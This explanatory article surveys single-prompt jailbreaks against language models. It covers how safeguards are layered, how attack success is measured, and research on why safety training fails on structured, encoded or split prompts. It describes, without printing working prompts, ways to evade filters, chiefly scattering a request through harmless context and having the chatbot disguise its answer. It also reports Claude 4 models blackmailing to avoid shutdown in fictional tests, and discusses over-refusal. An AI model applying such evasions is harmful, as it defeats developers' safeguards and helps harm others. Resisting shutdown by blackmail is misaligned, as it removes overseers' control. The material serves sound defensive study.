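# Single-prompt jailbreaks and how well language-model defences hold against them

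## What a single-prompt jailbreak is and how language models are defended

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will attempt almost any request written in ordinary language, so developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons or breaking into computer networks.

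A single-turn jailbreak uses one message, while a multi-turn jailbreak uses several, and the attacker can adjust each one to the model's last reply. A structured prompt presents its request as a list, code, a table or another format instead of a plain question. The format can also be a whole conversation merged into one message. Attackers can enter such prompts in the text box that every user has, without access to the model's inner workings.

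*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested known single-turn attacks on eight models whose weights anyone can download. Plain harmful requests drew unsafe replies 11.1% of the time. Attacks that wrapped the request in a structured container averaged 32.8%, while attacks that encoded the text, perturbed it or ordered the model to ignore its rules ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. The prompts are withheld because publishing them would make misuse easier and let developers train on the test.

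### What happens to a message

A well-defended service has safeguards at four points: before the model reads a message, in the model itself, as the model replies, and later, in the logs. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, both describe roughly this arrangement. The details differ by company and model.

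The first defence is input moderation. A moderation model, separate from the chatbot and often much smaller, reads the prompt and labels it safe or unsafe. Anthropic compares such a classifier to the labeller behind an email spam filter. If the filter blocks a prompt, the chatbot never produces a reply. But the filter checks only the prompt, and nobody can tell from that alone whether a question about a virus will lead to a school lesson or a laboratory protocol. The filter also has to recognise the request in whatever format it arrives.

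The next defence is the model itself, which learns to refuse harmful requests during safety training. When deciding whether to refuse, the model can use the whole prompt, everything earlier in the conversation and its full ability to read code or tables. But it learns to refuse from examples, so it may understand a harmful request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it there, a failure that researchers call mismatched generalisation. The model also usually has no record of what the same person asked in other conversations.

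OpenAI added a further check at this stage for Sol and Terra, two of the three GPT-5.6 models. Activation classifiers monitor the numbers the model computes to produce each word and flag patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When they flag one, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue.

Output moderation checks the text the user would receive, so it can catch a harmful answer however odd the prompt. But a filter that reads only the reply can miss harmful replies that look harmless unless read alongside the prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing separate input and output filters with one "exchange" classifier for this reason.

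OpenAI's monitoring system checks both prompts and replies, flagging anything about biology or cybersecurity and passing it to a slower reasoning model for a verdict. OpenAI reports that on a deliberately hard test set, the system's recall (the share of high-risk examples it flagged) was 87.7% for biology prompts, 89.7% for biology replies and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If the two checks covered the same conversations and their misses were unrelated, overall recall would be about 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The shortfall is modest in biology and large in cybersecurity, which suggests that the two checks tend to miss the same cases. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike.

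Reviewers read the logs after the model has replied, so they can't take back a dangerous answer, but they can spot patterns across conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, on a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each question could be innocent, but together they may point to an attack. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and searches the summaries for worrying patterns across an account, which can lead to a warning or a closed account. Reviewers' findings can also affect how the model responds later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained that model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

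All of this needs records, and some customers don't want their provider to keep any. Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition for businesses using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arguing that it could not otherwise detect sophisticated attacks that span several requests. OpenAI takes the opposite position in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). For customers who keep no logs with OpenAI, its existing checks evaluate each interaction separately. The company is testing a system that looks for patterns across interactions while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI staff would receive only the type and severity of an alert. Even with records, a jailbreak that works in one message is harder for this layer to detect because the successful attempt leaves only a single exchange, although the failed attempts before it may leave many more.

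Many models run with fewer safeguards than this. An open-weight model that someone downloads and runs has only its own training as a defence, unless that person adds filters. Definitions of a jailbreak also differ in which safeguards they cover. Maple and colleagues define it as a prompt that gets past the safeguards of a system, which may include filters. OpenAI defines it as a prompt meant to circumvent the model's refusal training, and runs its jailbreak test with the production filters switched off. A prompt can therefore succeed against the model and still fail against the service, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers attacked the model alone or the whole service.

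### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, with prompt injections. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in outside material, such as a web page or an email, that the model will read while working for someone else. The model then follows those instructions as though they came from its user. For example, someone who asks an assistant to summarise their inbox might set off a command that a stranger planted in one of the messages.

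The planted instruction need not ask for anything the developer forbids. Forwarding a file is an ordinary task, and it does harm here only because the wrong person ordered it. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics therefore helps little, because the model has to track whose instructions to follow. An attacker can combine injection with a jailbreak, but OpenAI tests the two separately, and progress against one has not meant progress against the other. On its test of injections through search results and function calls, where 1 is a perfect robustness score, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. Sol resisted jailbreaks, which OpenAI tested with multi-turn attacks, about as well as its recent predecessors did.

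### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge decides produced harmful help. The judge can be a person, but studies that collect thousands of replies mostly use a program, and the measured rate depends heavily on which program they use.

Many early studies searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without them as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this method can greatly overstate how often attacks succeed. They tried one class of attack with 50 requests on each of three models. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a stricter judge, gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 restated the request without refusing or answering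 it.

StrongREJECT grew out of this complaint. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, set out to measure how useful a reply would be to an attacker. A language model reads the forbidden request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The program converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them:

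score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. If a reply that isn't a refusal is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, those ratings become 0.75 and 0.5 on the new scale, and the reply scores their average, 0.625. Because the ratings are whole numbers, scores move in steps of 0.125.

Souly and colleagues compared the judge with people on 1,361 replies. Its scores differed from the human ones by 0.08 on average, against 0.58 for phrase matching. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) later checked six judges against human verdicts on two datasets. StrongREJECT's method agreed with people in 89.5% of cases on one dataset and 93.0% on the other, which is good by the field's standards but still leaves up to about one verdict in ten wrong.

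To turn scores into a success rate, researchers pick a threshold and count each reply that scores at or above it as a success. Suppose an attack produces ten replies that score 0, 0, 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1.

| Threshold | Replies that reach it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 1.0 | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The replies are the same in every row. At a threshold of 0.25, vague or partial help counts. At 0.70, an answer must be fairly specific and convincing, and at 1.0 it must get full marks on both. If a score had to exceed the threshold rather than just reach it, the top row would fall to 50% and the bottom row to zero.

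The threshold can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. If a second attack's ten replies all scored 0.375, its average would be close to the first attack's 0.39, but it would succeed every time at a threshold of 0.25 and never at 0.70. Someone worried about a novice collecting fragments might care more about the second attack, while someone worried about complete instructions would care more about the first.

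Repetition inflates success rates too. A best-of-three score counts an attempt as successful if any of three versions of it worked. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time on each independent try would score about 66% without being any better. Nguyen and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries. Real attackers can try again, so counting repeats is legitimate, but a best-of-three score should not be compared with a single-try score. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to comparing one medical treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate. They say success rates should be compared only if the rates describe comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately.

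Judging replies accurately is hard. When Maple and colleagues checked the MLCommons benchmark's automated judge against human labels, it had missed 16.4% of harmful replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates cannot have held across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies could hardly have produced an overall unsafe rate of 18.7% under attack. The labelled sample presumably contained a larger share of difficult cases. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as precise, and the percentages are best read as rough comparisons between kinds of attack.

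### The cost of blocking too much

Safeguards can also block harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a student's about how a toxin works. These errors are called false positives. A defence that blocked every message would reduce the attack success rate to zero but would be useless. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". In their tests, three of eight models gave fewer unsafe replies to attack prompts than to the same requests in plain words. Those models may have been robust, may have failed to understand the prompts, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it contained. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

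Even a low false-positive rate affects many people, because most traffic is harmless. Anthropic reports that its first generation of these classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million, and that the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 per million, during a month of real use.

Developers can reduce needless refusals by tolerating more unsafe answers, or the reverse. On OpenAI's test of biology requests, GPT-5.4 avoided unsafe answers to 96.1% of the most severe prompts but needlessly refused about 30% of the benign ones. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers to slightly fewer of the severe prompts (94.3%) but refused only about 1% of the benign ones. OpenAI made the opposite trade in cybersecurity, where Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The company accepts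 that this will obstruct some legitimate work, and lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### Three views and four questions

Some researchers think safety training does not carry over to unfamiliar formats, so a structured prompt can get the model to help with a request it would refuse in plain language. Others think layered filters can make bypasses rare and difficult, even if the model itself remains easy to jailbreak. Others argue that no filter can catch everything, and that developers should plan for their safeguards to fail.

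Much of the disagreement is about what the evidence shows on four questions. Is a conversation more effective as a jailbreak when it is merged into one prompt than when it is spread over several messages? Do separate moderation models catch reformatted requests, or do they miss the same ones that the main model fails to refuse? Are safeguards becoming harder to bypass? How much should a single bypass count, when some yield one vague answer and others work on most harmful requests in a domain?

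## The view that safety training does not carry over to unfamiliar formats

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why a model that refuses a harmful request in plain words may answer it in another form. One reason, which they called competing objectives, is that the goals of a model's training can conflict. Developers train a chatbot to predict ordinary text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or by producing text that would be very unlikely in its training data. The model's other training then favours answering, and sometimes this outweighs the safety training.

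The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text in an enormous range of languages, codes and document types, but safety training covers only some of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting, where the model learns the patterns in its examples but misses the rule behind them. A structured prompt can exploit both weaknesses, but the claim about unfamiliar formats rests mainly on mismatched generalisation.

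Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompting methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and labelled the replies by hand. They first used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. When the requests were worded plainly, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of them and Claude to none. The most effective method for each model raised the rate to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. These methods worked about as well on 317 requests that the researchers had not seen when they designed the attacks.

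Those methods combined several weaknesses, so their success doesn't show which cause mattered. Some narrower comparisons are more informative. When the researchers changed the part of an attack that was meant to set the model's goals against each other, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22% to 6% in one case and from 25% to 0% in another. For mismatched generalisation, the most useful comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of requests written in a common text encoding, because it mostly couldn't read them, while GPT-4, which could, gave harmful answers to 34%.

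Wei and colleagues concluded that bigger models alone would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, whatever its size, and a more capable model can read more formats, each of which safety training must cover. Defending a model against one kind of attack also did not protect it from the rest. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, apparently because it had learned to refuse harmful role play, but other methods still worked on it. It also refused a harmless request set in the same role play, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the role play itself.

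All of this evidence was indirect, because the researchers couldn't inspect either company's training. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and said researchers did not understand well enough why safeguards fail against particular attacks.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, because they did the safety training themselves. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, that had only been pretrained, and taught it to refuse harmful requests. As few as 800 examples were enough for it to handle plainly worded requests well, but it did poorly against four kinds of jailbreak that its training had not included. When the researchers plotted the model's internal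 representations of different prompts, plain harmful requests were well separated from harmless ones, while the jailbreaks were mixed in with the harmless ones. Mismatched generalisation would produce this pattern, although a plot of one small model can't establish that larger ones fail in the same way.

Anthropic, which can inspect its own training data, reached a similar conclusion about a different failure. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of training had encouraged this, and concluded that it came largely from gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was chat without tools. The models' behaviour improved faster when the team added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing chat exercises,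 even though the tools were no use for the task.

The 2026 MLCommons jailbreak results partly fit this view. Putting prompts in structured containers nearly tripled the rate of unsafe replies, while encoding the text, which worked well against GPT-4 in 2023, raised it only slightly. Either safety training now works on encoded text or the tested models couldn't read it.

### Holding the meaning constant

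Many jailbreaks change both the content and the format of a request. A role-play prompt, for instance, also asks for a performance, so a model that answers it may have failed because of the fiction rather than the format. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of format by comparing inputs that have the same meaning.

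Their definition starts with two sets of inputs and a mapping, M, that pairs each input x in one set with exactly one input y in the other. A pair counts as equivalent if both inputs have the same core meaning and are equally harmful. Researchers can check for the same meaning by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text means) or by using a conversion that reasonable people would accept as preserving meaning, such as translation. Equally harmful means that I(x) = I(y), where I is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one.

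A system is "M-link safe" if, whenever it replies safely to an input, it also replies safely to that input's partner. Suppose x is the question "How do I get red wine out of a white cotton shirt?" and y is a small table that lists the stain, the fabric and the help wanted. They mean the same thing and are both harmless, so I(x) = I(y) = 0. If the model recommends cold water and detergent both times, the pair passes. If it gives that advice for the question but responds to the table by recommending a mixture of cleaning products that gives off poisonous gas, the pair fails and the system is not M-link safe.

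A model passes if its two replies are both safe or both unsafe, so one that recommended the poisonous mixture both times would pass. Link safety therefore measures consistency, and is useful only in a model that already handles one of the two formats well. Taken literally, it is also strict. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give both a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, and would then fail even if M linked every input to itself. A difference between formats is evidence about format only if it is larger than the difference between repeated tries in the same format.

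Broomfield and colleagues describe a strong and a weak version of the goal. In the strong version, a safe reply to one input guarantees safe replies to all equivalent inputs, whether they are in another language, in an image or spread over several messages. The weak version also requires the meaning to stay the same, but it covers only attacks that people can understand and explain, that work on more than one model, and that work for many harmful requests without being adapted to each. It therefore excludes most attacks based on competing objectives, because they alter the request, and seemingly nonsensical strings that a computer finds by trial and error. A system could meet the weak goal and still be vulnerable to both, but the researchers argue that the narrower problem is easier to solve and that solving it would eliminate a large group of jailbreaks.

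### Results by structure

For the main text experiment, the team generated 4,136 harmful instructions and disguised each in a simple code. Every instruction appeared in six structural variants: as one message or split over several, with the answer requested in cipher, Welsh or Tamil. That made 24,816 examples. The eight models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, three sizes of Claude 3 and two of Llama 3, all released by May 2024. The researchers tested the models without external filters, so the results concern safety training alone. For five of the models, Broomfield and colleagues report these attack success rates:

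| Model | Cipher, one message | Cipher, split | Welsh, one message | Welsh, split | Tamil, one message | Tamil, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 27% | 61% | 30% | 32% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26% | 40% | 84% | 72% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 21% | 11% | 8% | 36% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 43% | 48% | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-4 preview | 42% | 48% | 58% | 4% | 19% | 3% |

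The single message succeeded more often in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including all five in Welsh. With cipher output, splitting the request worked better against three models and worse against two. The paper's overall averages are higher for split messages, at 24.1% against 21.0% for single ones. These averages must weight the prompts differently, because the table's single-message average would be above 21.0% even if the other three models scored zero. The figures support the claim that format matters, since GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 58% of the Welsh requests in one form and 4% in the other, but they don't show that one structure is generally more dangerous.

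The researchers also counted how many successful attacks worked in only one structure. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single message. Random variation alone should make these two figures about equal.

This experiment has no plain-language baseline, because undisguised requests almost never worked in early trials. The team instead compared two unusual formats with each other. A second experiment, with 500 harmful instructions and six models that accept images, includes plain English text. Averaged across the models, plain text succeeded about 4.5% of the time. Putting part of the text into one image raised that to 16.4%, and spreading it over several images raised it to 28.4%. This is stronger evidence for the view, because its baseline is a format in which the safety training mostly works.

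All these rates use a generous definition of success. Broomfield and colleagues scored replies with StrongREJECT and counted any score above zero, in any run, as a success, so a single vague reply counted as much as complete instructions. In GPT-4o's weakest image format, the success rate was 50% but the average score was only 0.20. The experiments are good evidence that changing the format can affect whether a model refuses, but much weaker evidence of how often it gives a useful answer.

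### Is a split request the same request?

Splitting a prompt into several messages changes the model's input even if the user's words stay the same, because the model also reads its own replies between the pieces. In one example from the paper's appendix, the model refused the single-message version. When it received the same material in pieces, it acknowledged each one, restated what it had received so far and asked for the rest. By the time the actual request arrived, the conversation contained a long record of cooperation, and the model complied. This is a real weakness, but it may be due as much to the influence of the earlier replies as to the unfamiliar layout. If so, comparing one message with several is a poor test of semantic equivalence.

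*MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn attack may beat its rivals simply because it can make more attempts or change course as it goes. Broomfield and colleagues fixed the messages in advance, so their split version had neither advantage.

Harmless tasks are a useful check because safety training should have little effect on how well a model solves a maths problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. They gave each model the instruction in three ways: in full, in pieces over several turns, and with all the pieces at once in a bulleted list. Spreading the instruction over several turns reduced performance by an average of 39%. With the bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance.

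Spreading a task over several turns changes how models behave even when the task is harmless, so researchers can't assume that a difference between single-turn and multi-turn attacks reflects safety training. The low success of split prompts in Welsh, for example, might mean only that the models lost track of the task. By contrast, models handle a bulleted list almost as well as the original instruction, so a model that refuses a plain request but answers the same request as a list probably hasn't misunderstood it. Comparing single prompts with each other is therefore a cleaner test of the view than comparing a single prompt with a conversation. However, the smallest models kept only 86% to 92% of their performance when given a list.

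Laban and Hayashi also found that splitting made results much less consistent. The gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled, while its best attempts got only 16% worse. If the same is true of harmful requests, counting an attack as successful when any run succeeds will give the split version a higher success rate, even when the typical reply is no more harmful.

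Researchers disagree about why models get lost in multi-turn conversations. Laban and Hayashi attribute the problem to unreliability, in that models guess at missing details early and then stick to their guesses. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but that the conversation doesn't convey the user's intent clearly. On that account, a request split into fragments expresses its purpose less clearly than a whole one, so the two are not fully equivalent for the model, even if a human reader would think so.

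### Failing to refuse or failing to understand

A model that can't decode a harmful request can't knowingly refuse it or usefully answer it. Misunderstanding could therefore make a model look safer than it is, and could also cause differences in results between formats that have nothing to do with safety.

Broomfield and colleagues had another language model judge whether each reply showed that the tested model had understood the request. They then recalculated the success rates using only the requests that the tested models understood.

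| Kind of prompt | One message: all | One message: understood | Split: all | Split: understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer requested in cipher | 20.2% | 38.6% | 23.7% | 54.1% |
| No cipher in the answer | 21.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% | 26.7% |

For cipher answers, the difference between one message and several grew from 3.5 percentage points to 15.5 once misunderstood requests were excluded. It should have shrunk if misunderstanding explained it. The researchers suggest that better models will understand more of these requests and may therefore answer more of them, as GPT-4 did with encodings that GPT-3.5 could not handle. The recalculated figures may be too high, though, because a bare refusal gives the judge little sign of whether the model understood. If the judge tended to class bare refusals as misunderstandings, excluding them would inflate the success rate.

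In the Welsh and Tamil tests, models understood 44.82% of the requests written as text but only 2.83% of those in images. A low success rate for the images is therefore not evidence that safety training worked. Some high rates are suspect too. Welsh text in a single image had a reported success rate of 86% against GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o understood just 3.6% of the requests in that format. Even if every understood reply came from a different request, understood requests could account for a success rate of at most about 11% over three runs. Unless the two measures used very different samples, most of those "successes" were replies that scored above zero without answering what the prompt asked.

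This objection applies less to the image results in English and to simple formats such as lists, which models read easily. For low-resource languages and elaborate codes, a success rate means little unless the study also measures how well the model understands the language or code.

### Training a model to reason about its rules

The main reply to this view is that refusals generalise badly when a model learns them by imitation. A model that instead learned the rules, and how to work out whether a request breaks them, could apply its full reading ability to an unfamiliar format.

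OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced an influential method of this kind, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models, starting with o1. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI first trains such a model to be useful, without safety data. It then puts the relevant safety policy before each training conversation, has a model reason and answer, and deletes the policy from the resulting examples. Training on those examples teaches the model to recall the policy and apply it without being given it. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a separate model with access to the policy scores the answers.

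OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that its safety training generalised strongly to unfamiliar situations. It published an example in which o1 decodes a disguised request, notices the attempt to trick it and refuses. Wei and colleagues had found that GPT-4 mostly failed to understand the same code. They predicted that later models might learn to read it, and that each such ability would give attackers more options. In OpenAI's example, reading the code helped o1 refuse, but one example can't show how often that happens.

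Wang and colleagues suggested why the method might work. They let their refusal-trained model produce up to 128 replies to each jailbreak and judged the best one. This cut attack success by an average of 60% compared with a single reply. They took this as a sign that the model already had the knowledge to recognise the unfamiliar attacks but didn't reliably use it. The test is lenient, because if one refusal among 128 replies is enough to pass, a model that refused only 2% of the time would pass on about 92% of prompts. It does show that the model could refuse these attacks. Wang and colleagues also report that training the model to reason through each request improved its resistance to attacks it had not seen.

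Kutasov and colleagues found a similar advantage in teaching reasons, though they tested the blackmail scenarios and others like them, not jailbreaks. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a temptation much like those in the test and resisted it. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant weighing its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user on an ethical dilemma, reduced misbehaviour as much as the best of the test-like data and led to better behaviour on a broader audit. The models in these experiments did not use a hidden chain of thought, so the benefit came from the explanations in the training examples, not from extra thinking before each answer.

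Extra thinking does not reliably protect models against jailbreaks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which switching off a model's thinking improved its defences. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) describes attacks that hijack a model's safety reasoning, and cites assessments that stronger reasoning alone does not remove the risk. Safety reasoning may also depend on the format in which the model learned it. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* suggests, as an interpretation, that a model taught to reason about safety only in English may do so less reliably in other languages.

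*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) provides the most relevant evidence in this dispute. Training on harmless reasoning problems had weakened the refusals of several small models. Brief training in safety reasoning, using only plainly worded harmful requests, restored them. The retrained models also resisted several kinds of jailbreak that the safety training had not included, so it did carry over to some new formats. They did less well on WildJailbreak, a collection with nearly 5,000 jailbreak tactics, and using more safety-reasoning examples brought no clear improvement. The researchers concluded that the training needed to include jailbreaks as well as plain requests.

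Other researchers train on jailbreaks directly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a "failure of invariance", much as Broomfield and colleagues do, and trains a model to give a disguised request the same refusal it gives the direct one. The method trains on 100 harmful requests and is tested on another 100, all disguised in the same way, so the test measures whether refusals carry over to new requests but not to new formats. Kutasov and colleagues also consider direct training sensible for a specific known jailbreak.

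In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), safety training that rewards careful reasoning raised the defence rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open-weight model, from 84% to 100% on the broad WildJailbreak test. A perfect score is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety training can't cover a wide range of disguises. But WildJailbreak is a fixed set of prompts that developers can study in advance, and attackers can look for formats that aren't in it.

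## The view that layered filters can make bypasses rare and costly

Anthropic is the most prominent defender of layered filters, and its researchers accept much of the case against safety training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that when they trained models on successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to code. They instead placed separate moderation models around the chatbot. A developer can retrain such a filter without changing the chatbot, and the filter has only one task to learn.

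Proponents of layered filters don't claim that any single filter is reliable. They compare the filters to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but an attack must get through every slice. They aim to make successful attacks rare and very time-consuming. Ideally, a successful attack would also leave the model less capable.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on novices who could not build one unaided. Such a person can't check the model's science, so the answers have to be reliable. They also have to be detailed and cover nearly every question that comes up. A jailbreak that draws out one good answer doesn't meet these conditions, but a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, does. The filters' designers therefore treat universal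 jailbreaks as the failure that matters most.

A simple model in the paper shows how partial protection might add up. Suppose a project has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. With an unguarded model, the chance of finishing is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. Sharma and colleagues' most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they assume full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of finishing falls to about 0.0002%, roughly 36,000 times lower. (The paper puts the reduction at about 100,000 times, using the median of simulated runs.)

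Much of this effect comes from assuming that the steps are independent and that a failed step ends the project. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real novice could notice that something had gone wrong and ask again. The model also covers only attackers who lack a universal jailbreak, and for anyone who had one, the figure would return to 7.7%.

### How the first classifiers worked

Anthropic described the first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. They are named after a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, restrict help with obtaining or purifying controlled chemicals but permit high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Without the permitted categories, the classifier tends to block anything that sounds like chemistry.

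A language model with no safety training then writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies, and a second model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting the originals in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these methods. A third model writes new attacks, and the developers add many harmless conversations from contractors.

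This variation is meant to fix mismatched generalisation in the filter. Developers train the classifier on the same request in many forms, all with the same label. Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved when they used more kinds of variation, more training data or a larger classifier. If a new format gets through, developers can add it to the list and generate more examples without waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

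The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole prompt and predicts a label. After each token (a word or part of a word) the chatbot writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. To train the output classifier, the researchers first score each token's estimate separately, which keeps learning stable. They then gradually switch to scoring the highest estimate so far, because one high estimate is enough to stop a real reply.

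When an output classifier stops a reply partway, the user has already seen the beginning. Sharma and colleagues checked about 10,000 replies to attacks and found 117 (1.17%) that the classifier had cut off only after harmful material had appeared.

### What the first tests found

The best-known figures for robustness and for cost come from two different systems. The robustness figure comes from a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

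None of the 113 reports in Sharma and colleagues' study contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine reports contained answers that detailed to more than six questions. No report had more than five answers that matched the unguarded model's full detail. Many of the higher scores also overstated the danger, because testers had earned them with very long replies or with answers to a milder question than the one set.

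The prototype, however, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks that much ought to be hard to get past, so this result is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would resist jailbreaks.

The figures for added computation and refusals come from a later version, built from smaller models and covering only chemical weapons. It needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded chatbot and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The company's own summary, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this rise, about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. In an automated test of 10,000 generated jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but the attacks were fixed in advance, so they could not be adapted to the filter.

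Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of defences. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the input classifier, which is the kind of gain layering is meant to produce. Safety training added almost nothing, though the starting rate was low because testers had often changed the question to get past the classifiers.

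In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a system that used classifiers to guard against chemical-weapons questions. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours in total trying to break it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did over the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It points out that an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have patched a live service.

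Each added filter layer also adds software that can fail, as happened in the earlier bounty programme. One report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

### Two weaknesses and what they cost the attacker

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that further testing exposed in this design. First, an attacker can evade the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through a larger, harmless context, so that no single part looks dangerous, and leaving the chatbot to reassemble it. Many structured prompts exploit this weakness. Second, the output classifier has no access to the prompt, so an attacker can evade it by having the chatbot disguise its answer. When an attacker combines the two techniques, each filter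 has only part of the evidence needed to recognise the attack.

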